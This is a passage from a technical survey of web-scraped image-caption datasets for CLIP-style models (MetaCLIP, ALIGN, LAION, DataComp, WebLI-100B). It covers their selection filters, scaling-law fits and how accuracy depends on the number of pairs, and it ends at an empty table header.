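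The selection step reads only text, so it can run before anyone downloads the images, which made a much larger search practical. Xu and colleagues went through all 90 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2023, found 10.7 billion matching pairs, and downloaded only the selected images. The same cap of 20,000 now gave 1 billion pairs, and a cap of 170,000 gave 2.5 billion. With the number of samples seen unchanged, the ViT-L/14 scored 79.0% when trained on the smaller set and 79.2% when trained on the larger one. The two models did about equally well overall, but the one trained on the smaller set, which gives rare entries more weight, was better on birds and flowers.

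MetaCLIP's matching and capping steps used no trained models, but its full pipeline used one model to remove unsafe images and another to find duplicates.

### Captions in other languages

MetaCLIP discards every caption that isn't in English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages. Its program identifies the language of each alt-text and then uses a separate list for that language, because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" means "with" in German but usually refers to a university in English.

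The English cap of 170,000 would be far too high for a language with few pairs, because hardly any of its words would reach it and the common ones would dominate. In English, entries below the cap account for 6% of all matches, so Chuang and colleagues set the cap for every other language to give the same 6%. A ViT-B/32 scored 61.1% on ImageNet with the English cap used for every language and 64.7% with separate caps. A model trained only on English still did better, at 67.5%.

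Part of that gap came from the number of samples seen in training. English makes up 44% of the worldwide set, so a run of the usual 13 billion samples includes fewer than half as many English samples as an English-only run. The team enlarged the batches to raise the total to 29 billion samples seen, which kept the number of English samples constant. A ViT-L/14 still scored lower than with English alone (78.8% compared with 79.5%), but the larger ViT-H/14 scored higher (81.3% compared with 80.4%). Adding pairs in other languages therefore helped a large enough model on an English test, but it required 2.3 times as many samples seen. Chuang and colleagues did not train an English-only model for 29 billion samples, so training longer on English alone might have helped as much.

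For some uses, the worldwide pairs were better even without extra training. After 13 billion samples seen, the ViT-H/14 trained on worldwide pairs scored about a point lower on ImageNet than the one trained on English pairs, but its accuracy on a test of landmarks from around the world was 65.8%, compared with 52.8% for the English model.

### ALIGN's lightly filtered pairs

Google's approach was almost the opposite of OpenAI's. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs of images and English alt text. They started from the procedure used to build the 3-million-pair Conceptual Captions dataset (CC3M), but dropped most of its cleaning steps.

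The remaining filters were simple. Jia and colleagues removed pornographic images, very small or narrow ones, and near-copies of test images. They also discarded alt-texts with fewer than three words or more than twenty, those containing very rare words or phrases, and those shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080". Texts like "file london barge race 2 jpg" stayed in. They did not cap common subjects, so the dataset roughly kept the web's mix of subjects.

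ALIGN scored 76.4% on ImageNet, close to the 76.2% of OpenAI's best model. But it used a different kind of image encoder and processed about 20 billion samples during training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the data. In smaller, more informative experiments, Google trained the same model on CC3M and on random subsets of the ALIGN data, then measured how often the top caption retrieved for an MS-COCO image was correct.

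| Training data | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| CC3M, 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% |
| ALIGN, 3 million pairs | 8.1% |
| ALIGN, 6 million pairs | 15.8% |
| ALIGN, 12 million pairs | 23.8% |

In equal numbers, the cleaned pairs were much better, but fewer than four times as many uncleaned pairs matched them. Looser filtering gave Google hundreds of times as many pairs, so it was worthwhile for a company able to train on them. Someone who can only train on a few million pairs would do better with the cleaned ones.

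Jia and colleagues also made a multilingual set of the same size, with captions in more than 100 languages. The model trained on it had an average English retrieval recall two points lower than the model trained on the English set. With the total number of pairs fixed, fewer were in English, as in the later MetaCLIP 2 experiments.

### How LAION used CLIP to choose its data

Google did not release its pairs either. The largest private dataset listed in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) had 6.6 billion pairs. No public English dataset on the list had more than 12 million, apart from LAION's own and YFCC100M, whose images are poorly described.

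LAION had started to close this gap a year earlier. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted images with alt-text from Common Crawl and dropped files under 5 kilobytes, texts under five characters and duplicates. They then calculated each pair's CLIP score, the cosine similarity between a trained CLIP model's embeddings of the image and its caption. After looking at examples, they kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, which left 413 million.

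LAION-5B applied the same method to about 50 billion images. The minimum score was 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, and this step alone removed about 90% of the pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion were in English and 2.26 billion in other languages. The software could not identify a language for the other 1.27 billion, which had texts such as product and place names.

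OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored the English pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes LAION as imitating WebImageText while still relying on the original model as a filter. Xu and colleagues call this a form of distillation, meaning that some of what CLIP learned from OpenAI's private pairs passes into the new dataset. A model trained from random weights on LAION-400M therefore depends directly on that dataset's 400 million pairs and, through the filter, on OpenAI's 400 million.

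Such a filter can also pass on CLIP's weaknesses. If OpenAI's model doesn't recognise a subject, a correct caption for it may get a low score and be left out of the new dataset. Simple rules can also remove good captions. Xu and colleagues note that a five-character minimum removes "dog".

### CommonPool

LAION's published datasets contain only the pairs that passed its filter, so researchers cannot use them to test different filters on the raw data. Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool, the candidate pool for their DataComp benchmark, to allow such tests.

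DataComp found about 88 billion distinct pairs of image link and alt-text in Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. It tried to download about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing sexual, threatening and other unsafe content left 13.6 billion pairs, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion, from which DataComp took a random sample of 12.8 billion. The pool's size depends partly on how many links DataComp chose to try, since it left about 48 billion untried.

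CommonPool has no quality filter, and experiments that compare filters on it start from all 12.8 billion pairs. Its link extraction may still have affected quality. Xu and colleagues applied MetaCLIP's selection to CommonPool and obtained 1 billion pairs. A ViT-B/32 trained on them scored 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for 1 billion pairs from their own pool and 65.5% for their original 400 million. They suspect that CommonPool missed good images because it includes only full web addresses beginning with "http", while many well-made sites use relative links to their own images.

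### Comparing and mixing six web sources

The datasets so far differ in source, size and filter all at once. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, looked more closely at the source. They used 15 million pairs each from YFCC, LAION and the stock-photo seller Shutterstock, 12 million each from the Conceptual Captions set CC12M and from RedCaps, which draws on 350 Reddit forums, and 5 million from Wikipedia. (The Wikipedia set is called WIT, an abbreviation that OpenAI also uses for WebImageText.)

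All the models had ResNet-50 image encoders. For each one, Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on one of its variants, such as ImageNet-Sketch. Models trained on the same source fell close to a single line, whatever the amount of data or length of training, and each source had its own line. More data moved a model up its line. A steeper line means that a model keeps more of its accuracy when the pictures change, a property researchers call effective robustness. Since the line does not depend on the amount of data, Nguyen and colleagues could compare sources with different numbers of pairs.

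No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps was the most robust on ObjectNet's household objects. LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock did much better than the other three on artistic renditions. The source made almost no difference on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble those in the original ImageNet. Wikipedia's pairs were carefully edited but were no better than pairs from sources with very little filtering.

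Mixing sources averaged their strengths instead of combining them. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between those for the two sources. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, a linear classifier that separates two classes. Each of two tests has an ideal direction, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the angles between those directions and the one that the classifier learns from its training source. The signal-to-noise ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how easy the tests are. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two accuracies, rescaled with the probit function so that their relationship becomes a straight line. Then

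$$z_2 \approx \frac{\rho_2\cos\alpha_2}{\rho_1\cos\alpha_1}\,z_1.$$

The fraction is the slope of that line. It depends on how well the source's direction matches each test, not on the number of training examples. Mixing two sources gives a direction between theirs, and therefore a slope between their slopes.

This result is about robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy. A second source can still raise accuracy on both tests by making the mixture larger, which moves the model further up its line, but the experiment shows that variety alone is a poor reason to add one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more pairs from the better ones. Their largest mixture had only 30 million pairs, but they argue that the findings should hold for larger sets because small CLIP models follow the same trend as OpenAI's.

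The same simplified model may partly explain LAION's success. If an existing model is more robust than one trained on the raw data, using it as a filter makes the new model more robust, but never more robust than the filter itself. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked whether OpenAI's CLIP is more robust than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl pairs.

### Withdrawn datasets and dead links

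LAION publishes links and captions, and users download the images themselves. It used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal images from LAION-5B, but warned that harmful ones would probably get through. LAION later withdrew the dataset after links to suspected child sexual abuse material turned up in it. In 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The same paper cites an estimate that 700 million of the images in the original 5.85 billion pairs were duplicates.

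Many of the links no longer work. When Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded the English research version of Re-LAION and DFN-2B, an open set chosen by a filtering network, for their 2025 study, about 30% of the links in each were dead. They obtained 1.4 billion pairs from each dataset. Two teams that download the same list a few years apart will therefore train on different data. CommonPool's index includes a digital fingerprint of each image, which users can use to check whether the image at a link has changed, but not to recover a missing image.

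After these losses, three open datasets (DFN, Re-LAION and DataComp-1B) each have about 1.4 billion pairs. Nezhurina and colleagues compared them by training CLIP models at many scales. DFN gave the best results on both ImageNet classification and MS-COCO retrieval. DataComp did better than Re-LAION on classification, and the two were about equal on retrieval. OpenAI's private pairs also seemed better than Re-LAION for classification but worse for retrieval.

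LAION's datasets are still widely used despite the withdrawal and the dead links. The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* calls them the most common open substitute for OpenAI's unreleased pairs.

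## How accuracy changes with the number of pairs

To study the number of pairs alone, Cherti and colleagues trained CLIP models on three amounts of LAION data, gathered and filtered in the same way: 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs. They also varied the number of samples seen and the size of the image encoder. They ran every combination for three encoders, but had enough compute for only one run each of the two largest, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, both on the largest dataset. The 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours and gave these ImageNet accuracies.

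| Image encoder | Samples seen | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 56.4% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3 billion | 57.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 13 billion | 60.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 61.3% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
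| ViT-L/14 | 3 billion | 61.1% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 64.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 64.8% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | – | – | 78.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13 billion | – | – | 76.7% |

For a ViT-L/14 trained on 34 billion samples, counting repeats, increasing the dataset from 80 million to 400 million pairs raises accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and cuts the error rate by 26%. A further fivefold increase, to 2 billion pairs, raises accuracy by only 1.3 points and cuts the error rate by 5%.

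With short training, the extra pairs don't improve accuracy. At 3 billion samples seen, the ViT-L/14 scores 69.3% with 400 million pairs and 68.9% with 2.3 billion. A run of that length covers the smaller set seven to eight times and the larger set little more than once, so the repeated passes evidently teach the model as much as the single pass over more pairs. The larger set gives higher accuracy only when training is long enough for repetition to limit the gains from the smaller one. Between 13 and 34 billion samples, the ViT-L/14 gains 0.9 points with the smaller set and 2.1 with the larger.

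Conversely, training for a long time on a small dataset can waste compute. A ViT-L/14 trained on 34 billion samples from a set of 80 million pairs goes through the dataset 425 times. That run took about 91,000 GPU-hours and reached 64.8% accuracy. The same network reached 69.3% with 400 million pairs and 6,700 GPU-hours.

Some of the small differences in the grid are probably noise. Two identical ViT-B/32 runs scored 63.3% and 63.7%. Batch size also varied, from about 32,000 to 90,000 pairs, and in control runs the larger batches added 0.2 to 0.5 points. The difference in batch size could explain most of the apparent drop for the ViT-B/32 at 13 billion samples, where the run on 400 million pairs had the larger batches. Batch size affects the ViT-L/14 comparisons less, because all nine runs used batches of 86,000 to 90,000 pairs.

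The last 1.6 billion or so pairs help slightly more on two other tests than on ImageNet. For the ViT-L/14 at 34 billion samples, average accuracy on five ImageNet variants rises from 54.2% to 65.3% with the first 320 million extra pairs, then to 67.6% with the rest. Its recall at 5 when finding MS-COCO images from captions rises from 59.8% to 68.6%, then to 71.1%. The last step therefore adds 2.3 and 2.5 points, far less than the 11.1 and 8.8 points from the first.

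### Error as a power of compute

Cherti and colleagues summarised their results with a power law,

$$E = \beta C^{\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ is the total training compute, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. They divided the runs into bins by compute, took the lowest error in each bin, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. For ImageNet, the exponent $\alpha$ was −0.11 for models trained on LAION's pairs and −0.16 for OpenAI's models.

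Halving the error requires multiplying compute by a factor $k$ for which $k^{\alpha} = 1/2$, or $k = 2^{-1/\alpha}$. This factor is about 545 for LAION's exponent of −0.11 and about 76 for OpenAI's −0.16. It is sensitive to small changes in the exponent, since −0.105 would give about 740 and −0.115 about 410. Doubling the compute lowers the error by about 7% on LAION's curve, for example from 25% to about 23%, and by about 10% on OpenAI's.

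This law's variable is compute rather than the number of pairs, and LAION's curve combines the effects of larger models, longer training and more pairs. The grid suggests that no single exponent describes the effect of unique pairs, because increasing their number by the same factor can cut the error by very different percentages.

Cherti and colleagues extended the curve slightly beyond their measurements. They predicted 79.1% accuracy for a ViT-g/14 trained for 34 billion samples on the 2 billion pairs, and 81.9% for a larger ViT-G/14 trained for 68 billion. These predictions hold only for similar data. The curve gives 75.6% for a ViT-H/14 trained for 13 billion samples, but the English-only model of that size in the MetaCLIP 2 experiments reached 80.4% with the same training length. The gain of almost five points apparently came from better-selected pairs.

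### Why OpenAI's pairs favoured classification

OpenAI's exponent of −0.16 comes from three Vision Transformers that all saw the same 400 million pairs 32 times, so it measures how much a larger network helps on those pairs. LAION-400M allows a nearly matched comparison with a different set of pairs. After seeing 13 billion samples, a ViT-B/32 has about the same ImageNet accuracy whether it was trained on OpenAI's pairs (63.4%) or LAION's (63.2%). OpenAI's lead grows to 1.3 points with a ViT-B/16 and 2.5 with a ViT-L/14, so larger networks gained more from OpenAI's pairs, at least on ImageNet.

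In image retrieval, error falls faster with compute for models trained on LAION's pairs than for those trained on OpenAI's. On MS-COCO, error scales as compute to the power −0.08 with LAION's pairs and −0.05 with OpenAI's. On Flickr30K, the exponents are −0.19 and −0.10, so halving the error takes about 38 times the compute with LAION's pairs and about 1,000 times with OpenAI's.

Cherti and colleagues suspect the cause is how OpenAI and LAION selected their pairs. OpenAI's query list, which included WordNet, may have brought its data closer to ImageNet. LAION filtered by the CLIP scores of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and retrieval tests rank images and captions by the same kind of score, so the filter may have favoured captions useful for retrieval. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. They proposed filtering the same web pages in several ways, for example with the stronger ViT-L/14,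 and comparing how the resulting models scale.

Later results suggest that one dataset can be good for both classification and retrieval. In tests by Nezhurina and colleagues, models trained on DataComp-1B did as well on classification as those trained on OpenAI's pairs, and better on retrieval. They also list a MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2.5 billion pairs, which were chosen with a query list like OpenAI's. It ranks the right MS-COCO image in its top five 71.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for OpenAI's model in the same evaluation. Some of that gain may come from having six times as many pairs, but the result shows that a model trained on pairs chosen with a query list can be good at retrieval.

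### Denser measurements with little repetition

Cherti and colleagues used only three training lengths, and even the shortest went through a set of 80 million pairs 38 times. In 2025, Nezhurina and colleagues made many more measurements at smaller scales, using 15 encoder configurations, from the small ViT-S/32 to ViT-H/14, and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples seen. Their dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs, so even the longest runs went through it only about 2.2 times, and repetition is unlikely to distort the fit.

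Their formula adds two terms to the simple power law:

$$E(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-a} + E_{\infty}.$$

The offset $B$ keeps the error from exceeding 100% at very small budgets, where the model performs at chance. The floor $E_{\infty}$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. For CLIP on ImageNet, with $C$ measured in billions of floating-point operations (GFLOPs), the fit gives $A = 57.9$, $a = 0.227$ and $E_{\infty} = 0.111$. The paper prints $B$ as 18.4, which works only if that number is the natural logarithm of $B$. $B$ is then about 97 million GFLOPs, and the formula gives an error of almost exactly 100% at zero compute.

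Training a ViT-L/14 for 12.8 billion samples takes about $2.1\times10^{12}$ GFLOPs, and its error under the formula is about 20%. The floor makes up 11 percentage points of that error, so more compute can reduce only the other 9. Halving those 9 points takes about 21 times the compute. No amount of compute can halve the whole error, because 10% is below the floor. Under the simple power law, 545 times the compute would halve it.

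To choose between the formulas, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted both to the runs that used less compute and predicted the results of those that used more. A ViT-H/14 at 3.07 billion samples scored 78.4%. The formula with a floor predicted 77.3%, or 77.9% after they added more runs to the fit, while the formula without one predicted about 80.6%. Including a floor therefore improves the predictions, but its exact value is uncertain. When they repeated the work with a constant learning rate, the floor for ImageNet barely changed (12.1%), but the one for MS-COCO retrieval fell from 21.6% to 8.9%. The implied ceiling of 89% on ImageNet is better treated as a feature of a curve that fits well over this range than as a limit on what CLIP can do.

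The formula also predicted the accuracy of a run four times as long as any used to fit it. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples, it gave 79.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. Gadre and colleagues had already trained that model on DataComp-1B and measured 79.2%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but repetition may have lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point, because their run went through the pairs about nine times and the prediction assumes mostly fresh pairs.

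The shortfall was larger for MaMMUT, a related model that also learns to write captions. The formula predicted 82.0%, but the trained model reached 80.3%, well outside the interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute this shortfall to repetition as well. Checking this would require an open dataset of 12.8 billion similarly filtered pairs, which does not exist.

### How many samples a given budget should cover

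A fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer samples or a smaller model on more. To estimate the best split for CLIP, Nezhurina and colleagues found the number of samples seen that gave the lowest error at each compute budget, then extended the trend. For the budget of the ViT-L/14 run above, they estimate that the best split is 23 billion samples, with an interval of 19 to 28 billion, and a model with 279 million parameters, compared with 428 million for the ViT-L/14.

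The smaller model's predicted score is 79.4%, practically the same as the 79.6% predicted for the ViT-L/14 at 12.8 billion samples. The smaller model takes less compute to run after training, but it needs almost twice as many samples, about 23 billion, and the estimate assumes that most of them are new. On DataComp-1B, that would mean 16 passes through the data. With 21% more compute, the estimated best number of samples rises to 26.4 billion, so it grows roughly as compute to the power 0.7. Larger compute budgets should therefore go more to data than to model size, until new pairs run out.

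The finding that DFN beats DataComp and Re-LAION comes from the same kind of fit, but over a narrower range, with at most 300 million samples seen and models up to ViT-L/14. No pair needs to appear twice in runs that short, so they compare how useful an average pair from each dataset is, but don't test how repeating pairs would affect accuracy.

### One hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest dataset reported before. They removed harmful images and personal information from the dataset, WebLI-100B, but did not filter it by quality or language. Each image is paired with its alt-text and the title of its web page. For comparison, they drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion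 pairs.

All models used the SigLIP loss and trained for up to 100 billion samples, which is one pass over the full set, 10 passes over the 10-billion subset and 100 passes over the 1-billion subset. Because compute is equal, the differences reflect both the benefit of new pairs and the harm from repetition. The models dropped half of the image patches during training to save compute. The largest model, a ViT-H/14, gave these results.

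| Test | 1 billion pairs, 100 passes | 10 billion pairs, 10 passes | 100 billion pairs, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| MS-COCO, right image ranked first | 35.1% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| MS-COCO, right caption ranked first | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Landmarks around the world, zero-shot | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming household objects | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
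| Dollar Street, guessing where a photo is from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Retrieval, seven low-resource languages | 13.4% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Retrieval, other languages | 46.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% |

Dollar Street contains photographs from homes at different income levels in many countries, and GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from several world regions. The guessing tests use a classifier trained on ten labelled examples per place. Wang and colleagues tested retrieval across languages with Crossmodal-3600, which has 3,600 images with human-written captions in 36 languages.

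On the standard tests, which Wang and colleagues call Western-centric, accuracy has almost levelled off. Adding 90 billion pairs raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and slightly lowers one of the two MS-COCO scores. A statistical test across all the standard benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.9, so differences at least this large would be common if the extra pairs had no effect.

The p-value for the cultural tests was 0.002. The larger dataset most improved the models' ability to recognise where a photograph was taken, with a gain of 5.4 points on Dollar Street. A ViT-L/16 improved by a similar amount there, from 35.9% to 41.7%. Accuracy in naming what the pictures show rose much less, by 1.2 points for household objects and 1.3 for landmarks. Accuracy on GeoDE's objects was already high and stayed at about 95%.

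Retrieval also improved in the seven languages that are rare on the web (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu), rising by 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.3 in the others. A smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, gained only 1.1 points in the rare languages and nothing in the rest.

Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, or about 360,000 pairs in the 1-billion subset, 3.6 million in the 10-billion subset and 36 million in the full set. The ViT-H/14's accuracy at finding images from Telugu captions was 1.8%, 15.6% and 20.4% respectively, so even for Telugu, most of the improvement came from the first tenfold increase in data. For Maori, which makes up 0.001% of the data, accuracy stayed below 1% at all three sizes.

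Other problems did not shrink with more data. Given a random ImageNet image and the labels "male" and "female", all the models matched the image to "male" about 85% of the time, whatever the dataset size. The gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street narrowed slightly for the ViT-H/14 and widened slightly for the ViT-L/16. Wang and colleagues also used their ViT-L/16 encoders as the visual part of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. The encoders trained on 1 billion and 100 billion pairs did about equally well, and the one trained on 10 billion did slightly worse.

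The best of these models scored 75.1% on ImageNet, below the 78.0% of the ViT-H/14 in Cherti's grid, which was trained on far less data (2.3 billion LAION pairs, with 34 billion samples seen). Wang and colleagues give three reasons: their pairs are in many languages, they dropped half of the image patches, and they did almost no filtering. On this English test of common objects, the language of the pairs mattered more than having twenty times as many. A ViT-L/16 trained for 30 billion samples on 5 billion unfiltered English pairs reached 75.7% in a separate run, while the same encoder reached only 71.5% after 100 billion samples of the multilingual mixture, about a third of which is in English.

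### The cost of repeating unfiltered pairs

In the equal-compute runs, the ViT-H/14 scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet after ten passes over 10 billion pairs than after one pass over 100 billion. With a hundred passes over 1 billion pairs, the drop relative to the single pass grew with network size, from 2.2 points for the ViT-B/16 to 2.7 for the ViT-L/16 and 4.7 for the ViT-H/14.

Longer training would not close the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger datasets. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off to the results for each dataset and estimated that, with unlimited training, a ViT-H/14 would approach an ImageNet accuracy of 73.3% on 1 billion pairs, 75.5% on 10 billion and 76.7% on 100 billion. The estimated limit for 1 billion pairs is below the accuracy the model had already reached with 10 billion.

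These figures agree with Cherti's grid, where 15 passes over 2.3 billion pairs gave accuracy 1.3 points higher than 85 passes over 400 million, and both gave far higher accuracy than 425 passes over 80 million. About ten passes appear to do very little harm, while several hundred waste most of the compute. The number of useful passes also depends on the size of the dataset and on the network, so neither study gives a universal limit.

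Repeating rare material can be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues retrained their ViT-L/16 models with each of the seven low-resource languages raised to 1% of the samples. In the 1-billion subset, this meant repeating each Bengali pair almost 900 times instead of 100, yet the error in finding the right Bengali caption fell from 91% to 76%. Training on the 10-billion subset without rebalancing gave an error of 66%, so new pairs helped more than extra repetition. With the full 100 billion pairs, rebalancing lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.3 points.

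### What quality filters remove

Wang and colleagues also compared three sets of 5 billion English pairs. The first was a random sample, the second contained the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored highest, and they selected the third with a classifier they had trained to recognise matching images and texts. A ViT-L/16 trained on each set for 30 billion samples reached these accuracies.

| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Trained classifier |
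|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Dollar Street, naming household objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Landmarks around the world, zero-shot | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a photo is from | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter improved ImageNet results slightly but removed much of the information the model could use to tell where a photograph came from. The trained classifier nearly halved accuracy on landmarks but gave the best results for household objects, so filters do not harm every test that involves unfamiliar places. Almost none of these losses appear in the average error on standard benchmarks, which was 23.2% for the random sample, 22.1% for the CLIP filter and 23.4% for the classifier.

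The filtered set's lead over the random set on ImageNet also depended on the length of training, falling from 3.5 points after 1 billion samples seen to 0.4 points after 30 billion. The lead did not shrink steadily in between, so the 0.4-point figure may partly reflect chance, but a filter tested only in short runs can look more valuable than it will be in a long one.

### A theory of how to divide compute

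Scaling curves describe particular experiments, but Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws*, tried to derive the best division of compute mathematically for a much simpler model than CLIP. Each pair is two noisy views of the same hidden signal, with signal and noise both drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A single $M \times M$ table of weights replaces the two encoders and scores how well two views match. Training takes $L$ steps, each using all $N$ pairs, so $L$ is also the number of passes over the data, and compute is proportional to $L N M^2$.

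Apart from an error that no model could avoid, and a cross term that the others keep in check, the loss has three parts:

$$M^{-q} + R^{-q/(2b)} + \frac{D(R,M)}{N}.$$

The term $M^{-q}$ is the loss from a model too small to represent all of the signal. The middle term is the loss from stopping training too early, where $R$ is the effective length of training, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. The last term is the loss from noise that the model learns from a limited sample. The constant $b$ describes how strongly the data's variation is concentrated in a few directions, and $q$ does the same for the signal that the two views share.

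Contrastive learning differs from ordinary regression in the quantity $D$. A regression model fits noise along single directions in the data, whereas a contrastive model matches two views, so it can fit noise in every combination of a direction in one view with a direction in the other. As training continues, the model fits more of these combinations, so the loss falls at first and later rises. Adding pairs delays the rise. Where the theory applies, $R$ can be at most about $N/M$, which limits how long one can usefully train on a fixed set of pairs.

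When the shared signal is not too concentrated ($q < 2b-1$), the best allocation is

$$N \propto C^{\frac{2b+1}{4b+3}}, \qquad R \propto C^{\frac{2b}{4b+3}}, \qquad M \propto C^{\frac{1}{4b+3}}.$$

With $b = 2$, for example, the exponents are 5/11, 4/11 and 1/11. Ten times the compute should then go toward about 2.8 times as many pairs, 2.3 times as many passes and a model dimension 1.2 times as large. If the shared signal is more concentrated, noise becomes the main obstacle and a somewhat greater share of the added compute should go to new pairs.

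This agrees in direction with the estimates by Nezhurina and colleagues, who also found that most additional compute should go to samples, but it doesn't establish how many pairs CLIP needs. Chen and colleagues describe their model as idealised and tested it only on artificial data, where the measured rates were close to the predicted ones (e.g. a slope of −2.01 against −2.00 for the effect of model size). The model leaves out non-linear encoders and small batches, and nobody has measured $b$ and $q$ for web images and captions.

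### Pairs and accuracy in released models

Outside controlled experiments, the number of pairs predicts accuracy poorly. In 2025, Nezhurina and colleagues compared released models with large (ViT-L) image encoders that cut each image into 256 patches. Besides models already mentioned, they included SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP; EVA-CLIP, which starts from already trained networks; and OpenMaMMUT, their own open version of MaMMUT.

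| Model | Unique pairs | Samples seen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 40 billion | 82.4% |
| DFN | 2 billion | 13 billion | 81.4% |
| SigLIP | 10 billion | 40 billion | 80.4% |
| OpenMaMMUT | 1.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 80.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 2 billion | 4 billion | 79.8% |
| CLIP on DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 79.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 12.8 billion | 79.2% |
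| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 75.5% |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 75.2% |

Using ImageNet during development contributed to the DFN and EVA-CLIP scores. DFN's developers tuned their filter on ImageNet, and EVA-CLIP started from networks already trained on it. That earlier training also helps explain how EVA-CLIP reached its score with only 4 billion samples.

OpenAI's model scores slightly higher than the LAION model, though it was trained on less than a fifth as many pairs and little more than a third as many samples. DFN comes within a point of SigLIP 2 with a fifth as many pairs. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained on the same number of pairs and samples, yet their scores differ by 1.9 points, more than Cherti's ViT-L/14 gained when its training data grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion.

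## Filtering the data to keep fewer, better pairs

In the DataComp benchmark from Gadre and colleagues, every participant gets the same candidate pool, training code and compute budget, so differences in results come from the choice of pairs. Released models differ in too many other ways to show how much that choice matters.

DataComp has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. At each scale the number of samples seen equals the size of the pool. The image encoder is a ViT-B/32 at the two smaller scales, a ViT-B/16 at the third and a ViT-L/14 at the largest. A training run takes about four GPU-hours at the smallest scale and about 41,000 at the largest.

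### DataComp's filters

The simplest filter applies fixed rules. It keeps a pair if the caption is in English and has more than two words and more than five characters, and if the image's shorter side is over 200 pixels and its longer side is less than three times the shorter. About 23% of pairs pass.

The CLIP-score filter keeps the 30% of pairs that score highest with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Gadre and colleagues tried several cutoffs, and this one worked best. They also reproduced LAION's rule, which keeps English pairs that score at least 0.28 with OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32.

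Two other filters select pairs that resemble ImageNet. One keeps pairs whose captions are in English and contain a word from ImageNet's class names. The other uses embeddings from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to group the pool's images into 100,000 clusters, and keeps a cluster only if it is the closest one to at least one ImageNet training image. The strictest filter keeps only the pairs that pass both the image-cluster filter and the CLIP-score filter.

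The table gives ImageNet accuracy for each filter at each pool size.

| Filter | Share kept | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion | 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
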